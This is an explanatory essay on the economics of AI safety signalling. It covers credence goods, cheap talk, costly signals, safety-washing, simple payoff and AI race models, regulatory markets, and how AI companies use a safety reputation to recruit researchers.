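# Why AI companies and researchers have reason to signal safety without paying for it

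## What a safety signal is and who it is meant for

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish a great deal about safety, including policies, test results, research papers, warnings and calls for regulation. Some of this material describes work that makes their systems less dangerous. It also shapes what job applicants, customers, investors and legislators think of the company, and their good opinion is worth money or influence. Academic and independent researchers face a milder version of the same incentive, since grants and publications go to work that looks useful. Since the 1970s, economists and sociologists have studied situations in which one side gains by being believed and the other has trouble checking its claims.

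By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the most capable general AI models, had declared such models dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing before release. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, examined what the companies had to gain from saying so. Analysts and former officials suggested public favour, political influence and a better reception from investors before planned stock market listings. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

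Commentators had asked much the same thing in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Griffin, in the Independent article *The real reason companies are warning*, called it a kind of reverse marketing, because a product that could end the world must be a powerful one, but added that the danger was real. Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, made a similar point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that he insisted was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends both. That seems right. People who gain from a claim have a reason to make it whether or not it is true. That is a good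 reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show why they made it.

### Signal, substance and audience

A safety signal is a statement or visible act that leads others to believe a company or researcher is careful about AI risk. Press releases and published principles are obvious examples, but Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts anything observable that carries information about a company, including what it visibly refrains from doing and what it leaves unsaid. On that view, a company cannot choose which of its acts others read as signals.

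Substance is work, spending or restraint that lowers risk, whether or not anyone sees it. An engineer who quietly fixes a dangerous flaw lowers risk without sending a signal. A company that publishes a list of principles and changes nothing else is only signaling. Many acts do both. OpenAI's pause may have lowered risk, and an OpenAI spokesperson also cited it to reporters as a reason for confidence in the company.

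An audience is a group whose belief about safety brings a reward. The groups differ in what they have to give:

| Audience | What it decides | What a reputation for care can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits and current staff | Where to work, and whether to stay | Scarce technical talent |
| Customers, including governments | Whose system to buy | Sales, above all to buyers who must answer for failures |
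| Investors | Where to put capital | Larger or cheaper funding |
| Lawmakers and regulators | What to require of companies, and when | Lighter or later rules, or a hand in drafting them |
| Research funders | Which projects to support | Grants |
| Reviewers and hiring committees | Whose work to publish, whom to appoint | Publications and careers |

Rosenstock adds competitors, who don't reward a rival for its good reputation but may hold back if they believe the rival is holding back too. A single public act reaches all of these groups, and they may interpret it differently. When a chief executive warns of catastrophe, an investor may mostly notice the power of the technology, a legislator the need for rules, and a job applicant the employer's candour.

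### Why outsiders struggle to check

Developers run many of the tests themselves and decide which results to publish. Several companies also use independent evaluators, but do so voluntarily. Andrew Strait, who recently left the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI has no universal testing standards like those for restaurants and aviation.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on whether they kept their safety pledges to the US government, based on the evidence its researchers could find. They found no relevant evidence that the image-generation company Stability AI had published safety evaluations. They found that Scale AI evaluated other developers' models, but found no evaluations of Scale AI's own product, Donovan. A reader cannot tell from such gaps whether a company did no safety work or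 did the work without disclosing it, and the company gets no point in either case.

Economists call products with this problem credence goods. They sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, someone who takes capsules of a herbal remedy for a year may still not know whether they contain the herb on the label.

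*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) works through the standard example of car repair. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether the mechanic replaced a part or only charged for it, or whether the car needed the part at all. Asking for the old part back helps the driver detect a charge for work not done, but it helps detect an unnecessary repair only if the driver can recognise a worn part. A published test report is similar. It can show that the company ran a test, but judging whether it was the right test, and hard enough, takes expertise that few buyers have.

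AI safety is harder to judge than a car repair. A driver notices if the car breaks down again the next day, but the gravest AI failures may be rare or come years later, so a record without failures proves little. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell and colleagues, argues that if consumers "wait and see" whether a system fails after release, they and the wider public are exposed in the meantime, and that irreversible failures become more likely as systems grow more capable and people rely on them for more. Consumers who cannot assess the risk also cannot knowingly pay more for a safer system, which removes an ordinary commercial reason to build one.

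The other difference is that the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, while an AI developer may not know whether its model is safe, even though it knows more about the model than its customers do. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that testers can assess the trustworthiness of general AI systems only imperfectly and cannot guarantee it. They attribute the acceptance of safety claims more to the practices companies built around the testing tools than to what the tools can establish. If so, full disclosure would narrow the gap between company and public but not close it.

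Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a market in credence goods can keep sellers honest under certain conditions. One condition is that either buyers can verify the service or the law makes the seller liable for an inadequate one. Verification is weak when testers share no standard, and liability is weak when harm is rare, slow or hard to trace to one model.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

When people cannot check a claim, they can still ask whether a dishonest speaker would have made it too. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described what game theorists call cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The phrase "we take safety seriously" has all three properties.

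Such talk can be uninformative even when the speaker is honest. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the case in which the sender wants the same response from the receiver whatever the truth is. For example, careful and careless AI companies both want customers to think they are careful. Both therefore send the same message, and customers who understand this learn nothing from it.

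Talk can inform, depending on how far the two sides want the same thing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that talk never informs and the view that communication generally works out well. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic model, summarised in *The Confidence Game* (2026), messages carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver move apart, until they carry none. A developer that tells a hospital its model misreads certain scans is fairly believable, because both lose if the hospital uses the model for those scans. A developer's general assurance about catastrophic risk is harder to judge. The developer shares some interest with its audience, since its staff would suffer in a catastrophe too, but it makes its sales this year, whereas the catastrophe may never happen.

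When words are not enough, an action that takes money, time or effort can sometimes inform people. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his worked example, education does not make anyone more productive, but it still informs the employer if more productive people can get it with less money, time or effort. They then get the education, the others decide it isn't worth it, and the employer can tell them apart. If education takes the same money, time and effort for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

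A costly signal, in the sense used here, is one that a careless company would find too expensive to imitate, so expense alone is not enough. A large donation to safety research may not qualify, since a rich and careless company can donate just as much. Letting outside testers look wherever they like comes closer, because a company with something to hide stands to lose more by it. Rosenstock borrows a comparison from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator leaps high in the air, which a slow gazelle cannot do well. Poisonous frogs advertise with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have those colours too. Published principles are more like the frogs' colours, because a careless company can publish them too.

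Spence noted that students need not think of themselves as signalling when they go to university. Likewise, a company that funds safety work out of conviction still sends a signal. He also noted that his model suits job seekers, who enter the market rarely, and that better-known participants can rely on a reputation for honest signalling instead. The big AI developers are few, famous and always in the market, which ought to favour honesty. But reputation depends on feedback. In Spence's model, employers learn after hiring how productive each worker is and correct any mistaken beliefs. Buyers of a credence good get that feedback very late or never, so a reputation for safety can survive for a long time on claims alone.

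### Formal structure and daily practice

Sociologists studying organisations reached a related idea. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards those structures as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival. The approved structure often suits the actual work badly, so organisations let their practice diverge from it and reduce internal control to avoid confronting the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

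A safety department, an ethics board and a published policy can all become decoupled from what a company does. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 forum post, describes several tactics, including building up a safety team and featuring it in the media while giving it little power. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) describes the most basic case, an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The safety team may do excellent work and describe it accurately while executives decide on product launches without consulting it.

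A safety team costs money for salaries and computing power, but having one doesn't show that a company is careful, because a careless company can pay for one too. The larger expense is a delayed or cancelled product, and that falls only on a company that lets the team's findings change its decisions. Outsiders can count a company's safety staff far more easily than they can tell how often the team's findings change its decisions.

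"Safety-washing" is the usual word for presenting a company or its work as safer than it is. It comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term, and *Beware safety-washing* arrived at it separately a few months later, though a commenter on the first post recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. Researchers soon adopted it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, applies it to companies that present gains in capability as gains in safety.

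### Three cases that look alike

The term "safety signal" covers too many different cases. A company that claims to be careful without reducing the risk may be lying, may have meant the claim and later given in to pressure, or may be doing exactly what it promised with no effect. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the press release, because it reads the same in all three.

Most people have insincere claims in mind, but these need not contain a false sentence. Rosenstock notes that a company can publicise a good score on one measure and omit a bad score on a related one, which is so common in business that few people call it deception. She also doubts that outsiders can ever tell an honest promise from one made to please customers and regulators, because nobody can observe an intention. The best evidence would be internal company records showing what managers knew when they made the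 claim, but outsiders seldom get them.

Competition can also weaken a company's commitment to safety claims it made sincerely. Askell and colleagues argue that if responsible development costs more than irresponsible development, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer everyone to be careful, yet each does better by cutting corners whatever the others do. The people who wrote a company's principles may then have described their intentions truthfully but given the public no information about how the company would behave. This explanation fits when a company's practice matches its claim at first, then departs from it when a rival moves ahead or the promise becomes more expensive to keep. Punishing false statements would do little to prevent this, since the claim was true when the company made it. A rule that binds all competitors might do more.

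Sincere work that does not help is the hardest of the three to see, for the company as well as its audiences. *Safetywashing* (2024), a research paper that shares its title with the forum post, concerns benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. Scores on some safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a better score may show only that the model is more capable. The paper reserves the term "differential" progress for safety improvements beyond those that come from greater capability. It also describes safety by association, where people label research as safety work by default because it came from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Everyone involved may believe in the work, and the company may have spent heavily and kept every promise. Such a company would pass an audit that checked only whether it did what it said.

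## When an unbacked safety claim pays: a simple model

Suppose a company can tell its customers that it tests every new system thoroughly before release, and assume for now that it cares only about money. Whether it should do the testing, only claim to do it, or say nothing depends on five quantities. It gains R if its audience believes it is careful. Making the claim costs s, which covers the report, the web page and the staff time. The testing costs C. If the company makes the claim without testing, outsiders find out with probability p, and it then loses L in fines, customers and reputation.

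A silent company gains and loses nothing. A company that makes the claim and does the work earns R − s − C. A company that makes the claim without doing the work saves C but risks exposure, so it earns R − s − pL on average. The term pL is the expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing 150 counts as a loss of 15. It plays the same role as the cost of lying that economists have added to cheap-talk models, work that *The Confidence Game* mentions. If p or L is zero, the only cost of lying is s.

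An empty claim therefore beats a real one when pL is less than C, and it beats silence when R exceeds s + pL. For illustration, let R = 100, s = 2, C = 40 and L = 150. These numbers are not estimates for any real company.

| What the company does | Formula | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the claim only | R − s − pL | 83 | 38 |
| Makes the claim and does the work | R − s − C | 58 | 58 |

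The company earns the same from a backed claim as from an unbacked one when p is 40/150, or about 0.27. Below that, it earns more by making the claim without doing the work. Above about 0.65, it earns less from an unbacked claim than from saying nothing.

R appears in both formulas for a claim, so it doesn't affect the choice between a real claim and an empty one. If customers start to care more about safety and R rises from 100 to 200, both gain equally. But if R were only 30, doing the work would lose the company 12, while an empty claim at p = 0.1 would still earn 13. R would affect the choice if exposure mainly meant losing the reward itself. L would then equal R, so a larger reward would give the company more to lose. Doing the work would become the better choice above p = 0.4 when R is 100, and above p = 0.2 when R is 200.

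Outsiders can wrongly accuse a careful company. If this happens one time in ten, the company also loses 15 on average, and p has to reach 0.37 before doing the work leaves it better off than pretending. Even a test that catches many careless companies gives them little reason to change if it also wrongly flags many careful ones.

A company can also do only the part of the work that outsiders are most likely to check. Suppose that part is a quarter of the work, costs 10, and cuts p from 0.4 to 0.1. The company then earns 73, more than it would by doing all of the work or none of it. Rosenstock expects this kind of drift wherever audiences reward a sign of good conduct that can appear without the conduct. She cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

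### Acts that only careful companies can afford

Now suppose nobody can expose an empty claim, but audiences can see an act of size k, such as opening a company's models to outside testers for k weeks. Each unit costs a careful company 1 and a careless company 4, because the careless company has more to hide. With R at 100, the careless company will imitate the act only if 4k is less than 100, which means k must be below 25. The careful company will perform it for any k up to 100. Any k between 25 and 100 therefore lets audiences tell the companies apart, as education lets employers tell job applicants apart in Spence's example. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

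The smallest act that works is just above 25, which leaves the careful company with about 75. A larger act would cost more without giving the audience more information. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) starts from the same least-cost outcome, then lets senders use AI to produce the work that others judge them by. This lowers the cost of imitation, and weaker senders can become indistinguishable from stronger ones again. In the example here, if the careless company's cost falls from 4 per unit to 2, the act has to be at least 50. If that cost falls to 1, no act separates the two companies. The paper also finds that conditions that rule out complete mixing may still allow partial mixing, with a few imitators hidden among the stronger senders.

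### When audiences discount everyone

If audiences can't tell careful companies from careless ones, all the companies make the same claim and audiences discount them all, which is called pooling. Suppose 30 of every 100 companies that make the claim do the work behind it. An audience that knows this share, but not which companies do the work, will offer each of them 30 instead of 100. A careful company then loses 12 by doing the work, while a careless one still earns 13 at p = 0.1.

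*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proves a version of this for companies that advertise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The title refers to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot spot a bad car pay only an average price. If buyers have to take the advertisements on faith, the only stable outcome is that good and bad agents are advertised alike and buyers have little trust in the claims. Buyers can tell the agents apart by their advertisements exactly when keeping up an exaggerated claim costs more than the claim brings in. The same condition determines whether companies make empty claims or stay silent in the simple model.

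Some companies may do the safety work out of conviction, whatever it pays. Their claims keep the reward above zero, which attracts careless companies that make empty claims. At p = 0.1, an empty claim costs 17, which is s plus the expected loss. If there are enough careless companies, they keep joining until the reward falls to 17, at which point only 17 claims in 100 are real.

Audiences can keep listening to safety claims even when some are empty. Rosenstock describes signalling as a repeated game in which people copy whatever worked before. A message gets its meaning from that history, so deception can only work if most uses of the message are honest. In her example, a shopper buys a 5 kg bag of rice and finds 2 kg in it. The shopper concludes that the vendor cheats, but still takes "5 kg" to mean 5 kg elsewhere. Empty claims can last as long as they are rare enough that people still benefit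 on average from believing such claims. Vague claims last longer, because a vendor can shrink a "bushel" more easily than a kilogram, and "rigorously tested" is vague in the same way.

She also reports a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can apologise after cheating. Cooperation evolves if apologies either reduce the apologiser's payoff or are hard to fake, provided that players meet again and some are willing to trust first. Her account of AI developers is a framework, not a solved model, so it gives no threshold comparable to 0.27. She also warns that results from such models can depend heavily on how they are set up.

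### A promise that becomes expensive to keep

So far the company has made only one decision, but it can also decide later to break its promise. Take p = 0.4, so that pL is 60, and suppose keeping the promise costs 40. The company makes the promise and keeps it, because that earns 58 and faking it earns 38. Then a rival releases a stronger model, and the company loses customers to the rival with every month of testing. Keeping the promise now costs 200 while pL is still 60, so the company breaks it. In general, a company that acts on profit breaks a promise once keeping it costs more than the expected loss from breaking it.

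This is how a sincere promise fails under competition. Even certain exposure would not have prevented it, because L is only 150 and the safety work costs 200. If the managers value the work itself at 30, they act as though it cost 170, which is still far more than the pL of 60. Some companies have kept promises that became expensive and others have broken them, so the size of pL matters.

The company could also withdraw the promise publicly. If it loses the whole reward by doing so, its payoff is −2, compared with 38 for a quiet breach. Public withdrawal is better for the company only when pL exceeds R, or when audiences give some credit for candour. If they still gave the company half the reward for an honestly weakened policy, withdrawal would yield 48, more than the quiet breach. Audiences that punish every admitted retreat as harshly as a lie make quiet breaches more attractive.

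Expensive visible acts do not solve this problem either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts models of military signalling to the question of how a state with powerful AI could convince others that it would not abuse it. Two of the four mechanisms it covers have close equivalents here. One is a sunk cost, which is money the sender spends up front, like the visible act of size k. The other is tying hands, where the sender arranges to pay a penalty, like L, if it later breaks its word. Spending k last year may have shown that the company was careful then, but that money is gone whether or not the company keeps its promise this year. A large enough L gives it a reason to keep the promise.

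### Why rivalry raises the cost

The model takes the jump from 40 to 200 as given. Race models are attempts to explain it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists several, including one by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race between two developers that lasts W rounds on average. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or skips them, which costs nothing and moves it forward v steps, where v is more than 1 (the paper calls this speed s). The developers split each round's market income b in proportion to their speed. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the safe one gets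 b/(v + 1) − c per round and the unsafe one gets vb/(v + 1). Whoever finishes first takes a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. With probability r, a developer that always skips precautions loses everything it has earned.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, use b = 4, c = 1, v = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000 in their main examples. With r = 0.6, those values give the following average payoffs per round to the developer named on the left:

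| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Skips precautions | 61 | 31 |

These payoffs form the prisoner's dilemma that Askell and colleagues described, so both developers skip precautions and get 31 each instead of 51. In the simple model's terms, most of the cost of being careful is now losing the prize to a less careful rival, and the direct cost of 1 is a small part.

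When the prize is large, the two developers do better together by both taking care if the risk r is above 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 here. But developers who copy whoever is doing best settle on care only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. Between those values, competition leads developers to skip precautions even though they would do better together by taking them. Below 0.33, skipping precautions is the better collective choice in the model, partly because a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. That assumption is hard to accept for the most serious AI risks.

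In many repeated games, people can sustain cooperation by copying their opponent's last move. Han, Pereira and colleagues found that this does not help in their race. They then let safe developers slow down unsafe ones by also slowing themselves. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both developers, safe play wins throughout the range of conflict. Punishment can also suppress risk-taking that is beneficial in the model, a problem they call over-regulation. Rewarding safe rivals avoided that problem in several of their scenarios.

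The 2021 paper adds promises. Before racing, two developers can agree to take precautions, and the agreement counts only if both join. Five types of developer compete:

- one that joins and keeps its word but never punishes
- one that joins, keeps its word and punishes partners who cheat
- one that joins and then skips precautions
- one that refuses to join and skips precautions openly
- one that refuses to join but takes precautions anyway

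A developer that joins the safety agreement and then cheats is making an empty claim. Cheating does not catch on when punishing a cheat slows the punisher much less than it slows the cheat. Developers who openly take risks dominate when risk is low, punishers when it is moderate, and developers who are safe without any agreement when it is high. Letting developers choose whether to commit reduces recklessness in the range of conflict and avoids over-regulation at low risk, compared with punishing all unsafe conduct. Some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher a lot. The results are much the same if an outside institution punishes the cheats.

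This result is far more hopeful for voluntary promises than the simple model's, mainly because a partner sees the unsafe choice and can punish it in the next round, so p is in effect 1. Punishment also reduces the speed that the cheat was trying to gain. We can learn little from the result about promises whose breach stays hidden, and the audience for a safety claim usually can't see a breach. The paper also models a population of 100 developers who learn by imitation, while only a handful of companies compete at the frontier.

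People do not always play such games by calculating expected losses. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a version of the race in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to the chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis, the most reliable predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafe, and participants who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because the participants made no safety promises and ran no company, but it suggests that raising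 L may do less than the formula implies when a developer can see a rival taking risks.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and profit alone can restrain them. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. So a company could keep a promise in one industry and break it in another with identical costs, because its rivals behave differently.

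Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress until release, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh assume the companies seek only profit, and note that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about harm to society. They also find that even very fast safety research does not remove the racing outcome.

### Paying someone to check

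The simple model takes p as given, but in practice p depends on testers, who have incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds testers' incentives to the race model. It studies regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. A diligent regulator spends 1 unit more than an idle one and catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, while an idle one catches none. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before choosing how to behave, and some take precautions only when the regulator is diligent. These companies behave like the one in the simple model, which does the work at p = 0.4 and skips it at p = 0.1.

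Suppose the government pays regulators 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch. A regulator that invests in catching them deters its companies from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a regulator that doesn't invest loses nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues call these payments bounty incentives and show that they barely change behaviour.

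The alternative, vigilant incentives, pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if an unsafe company slips past. When companies behave only if watched, a diligent regulator keeps 0.2 after its costs and an idle one keeps nothing. Because idle regulators catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence for diligence to be worthwhile. Some recklessness remains, because once companies have become safe by habit, an idle regulator keeps the full 1.2, so regulators relax and unsafe conduct gradually returns.

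In the simulations, a detection rate of about 0.6 best aligned companies' behavior with society's interests, assuming regulators slow any company they catch to half the safe speed. This rate isn't comparable to the 0.27 above because the penalties differ. Higher detection rates led to over-regulation of low-risk products, but this is less of a concern when the model includes large harms to outsiders.

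Bova and colleagues acknowledge that, under this scheme, the government can reclaim a payment only if it discovers what the regulator missed, so it needs capable inspectors of its own. They also discuss collusion between companies and regulators, and admit that nobody knows in advance what detection rate a real market would reach.

### Safety that customers pay for

So far in this model, the only financial reason to do safety work has been the fear of exposure. Safety work also prevents accidents, which cost money. If testing saves a company 15 in accidents, its net cost falls from 40 to 25 and the switch to doing the work moves from p = 0.27 to p = 0.17. But much of the saving may go to somebody else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a customer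 service chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers the loss.

The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. Each business then negotiates its fee, decides on its own safety spending and competes for customers. The developer gains from safety even though it pays for no accidents, because a safer model is worth a higher fee. But it collects only part of that value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. In the simple model, a developer that recovers a third of the 15 in fees has a net cost of 35, and the switch moves back up to 0.23. The competing businesses generally invest more than would maximise industry profit, because each wants an edge over the others.

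Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces total investment in this setting, though a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market. He contrasts this with an earlier model of one developer and one business, in which weak regulation could backfire. The results differ partly because the two models represent costs and competition differently, which is a reason not to draw a general conclusion from either.

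In Tsoy's model, the businesses know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate, so empty claims cannot arise. He also assumes that the businesses are similar, that there is one developer, and that regulation is perfectly enforced. He leaves out catastrophic risk to focus on ordinary errors that more training data can reduce.

The simple model also leaves out harm to the public. At p = 0.1 the company earns most from an empty claim whether the testing it skipped would have caught a rude chatbot or prevented a disaster. A worse disaster can raise L, the company's loss, only up to what the company is worth.

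## Safety reputation in hiring and keeping AI researchers

A reputation for safety can directly reduce what a company pays researchers, because those who want to work somewhere careful may accept a lower salary there or turn down a better offer elsewhere. The company saves the difference in pay every year they stay, and this saving is part of the reward R in the simple model.

### What a mission is worth to an employer

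Economists call this pay gap a compensating wage differential. Employers usually have to pay more for dangerous or unpleasant work, and can pay less for work that people want to do for other reasons. The size of the discount depends on how many people the employer needs. If it pays everyone in a role the same, the salary has to be high enough for the person who cares least about the mission. A company may be able to find 50 researchers who all care strongly about its mission, but probably not 5,000.

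A shared purpose can also make people work harder, as Besley and Ghatak (2005) showed in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. In their model, an employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus when a project succeeds. Some workers also get satisfaction from the success itself. For illustration, suppose success is worth 80 to the employer and the chance of success, in per cent, equals the bonus plus the value of the worker's satisfaction. For a worker who doesn't care about the mission, the employer's best bonus is 40, the project succeeds 40% of the time, and the employer earns 16 on average. For a worker whose satisfaction is worth 20, the best bonus is 30, the project succeeds 50% of the time, and the employer earns 25 on average.

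That gain depends on the worker believing in the mission. If the worker decides it is only publicity, the satisfaction disappears and a bonus of 30 yields a 30% chance of success. The employer then earns 15, slightly less than it would have earned from a worker who never cared about the mission.

The best-known evidence that researchers accept lower pay for things they value is *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* Stern (2004) surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered about a fifth to a quarter less. The discount disappeared in comparisons between different people, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Sauermann and Roach (2014) later asked doctoral students about to enter the job market how much extra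 pay they would want to give up publishing. The answers varied widely, and some students would have given it up for very little.

A safe company mainly benefits other people, unlike freedom to publish, which benefits the scientist personally. Two sets of field experiments come closer to testing whether workers value an employer's benefit to others. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, hired people for short jobs on two online marketplaces and randomly chose which of them read about the employer's social responsibility. Those who read about it asked for about 12% less pay on one marketplace and 44% less on the other. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real company to hire data-entry workers and varied both the wage and the wording of the advert. Presenting the work as socially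 useful brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% rise in wages would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

These were small, low-paid jobs, and the discounts may not carry over to people choosing between million-dollar offers. But the experiments do show that applicants respond to a message they cannot check, even when it takes little money or effort to send.

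A much smaller discount would still be worth a lot to an AI company. If 500 researchers who would each earn $1 million a year elsewhere accept 5% less, their employer saves $25 million a year. Keeping people longer could be worth even more. If 80% of them stay for two years instead of 67%, the employer has 65 fewer people to replace. If each replacement costs a year's pay, that saves $65 million over the two years.

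### How the companies recruit

AI companies have used safety to recruit researchers. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team and in the same announcement invited machine-learning researchers who had never worked on safety to apply. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who led that team, left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. Its founding statement promised to build one product, a safe superintelligence, to shield safety from short-term commercial pressure, and to hire a small team that would work on nothing else. This is a strong pitch, but the company has no products on sale and so no launches to delay, which leaves applicants with little evidence of how it would behave under pressure. The pitch also didn't keep its first chief executive, Daniel Gross, who left for Meta in the summer of 2025.

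Meta relied mainly on money. That summer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, as Mint reported. Some packages reached $100 million, and TechRepublic described others in the hundreds of millions. Google DeepMind's largest source of staff was transfers from the rest of Google, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers. Anthropic's rivals also used very high pay and strict non-compete clauses to try to keep staff, according to Fortune (2025).

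Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers, saying that it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He said on a podcast that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which can't be bought, and that some Anthropic employees wouldn't even talk to Zuckerberg. Exame (2026) reported that he told investors in March 2026 that only two people had gone directly from Anthropic to Meta. Mint named two engineers who left Anthropic for Meta in 2025, both of whom had worked at Meta for years before joining Anthropic.

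Two is a small number, but it can't be turned into a refusal rate because outsiders don't know how many people Meta seriously pursued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the public a similar message, conceding that Meta had hired a few great people but saying that none of OpenAI's best had accepted. However, an employer can decide after someone leaves that the person was not among its best.

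In the stock market prospectus it filed in 2026, Anthropic also listed as one of its "core advantages" that its mission and focus help it attract and retain leading researchers and engineers who want to contribute to a better future. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* relayed the passage from Business Insider. American investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so a company has more reason to be careful there than in a blog post. But the passage is too general to test, because it gives no figure for how many people the mission attracts or what they would have cost without it.

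### Telling rivals why they lost

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei describes how he uses Anthropic's reputation to influence its competitors. He writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X.

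Sukheja notes that Amodei described this habit in a November 2024 interview. Amodei said he asked recruits to write the company they had rejected a list of reasons, and that after about five such lists the company got sick of it. The practice is part of what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety as they do on price or quality. Amodei (2026) made the same aim explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026.

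In the simple model, the recruits' messages raise a rival's estimate of R, which a company can earn with a real claim or an empty one. A rival that learns it is losing researchers over X has a reason to be seen doing X, and how much of X it adopts depends on what the next candidate can see. Publishing a safety framework is enough if candidates ask only whether the rival has one, but not if they know people on its safety team and ask how often the team's findings have delayed a launch.

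Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, is the practice that best fits Amodei's account. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that Anthropic had funded this work for years without commercial benefit, that recruits told other companies it was why they had chosen Anthropic, and that those companies then built teams of their own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published interpretability methods that other researchers use, so they adopted the work as well as the name. No law required it and few customers were asking for it, which makes pressure from recruits a plausible cause. However, OpenAI was already doing interpretability research before Anthropic existed, under Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic. Interpretability is also fairly cheap, since it takes salaries and some computing power but doesn't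 require a company to hold back a product.
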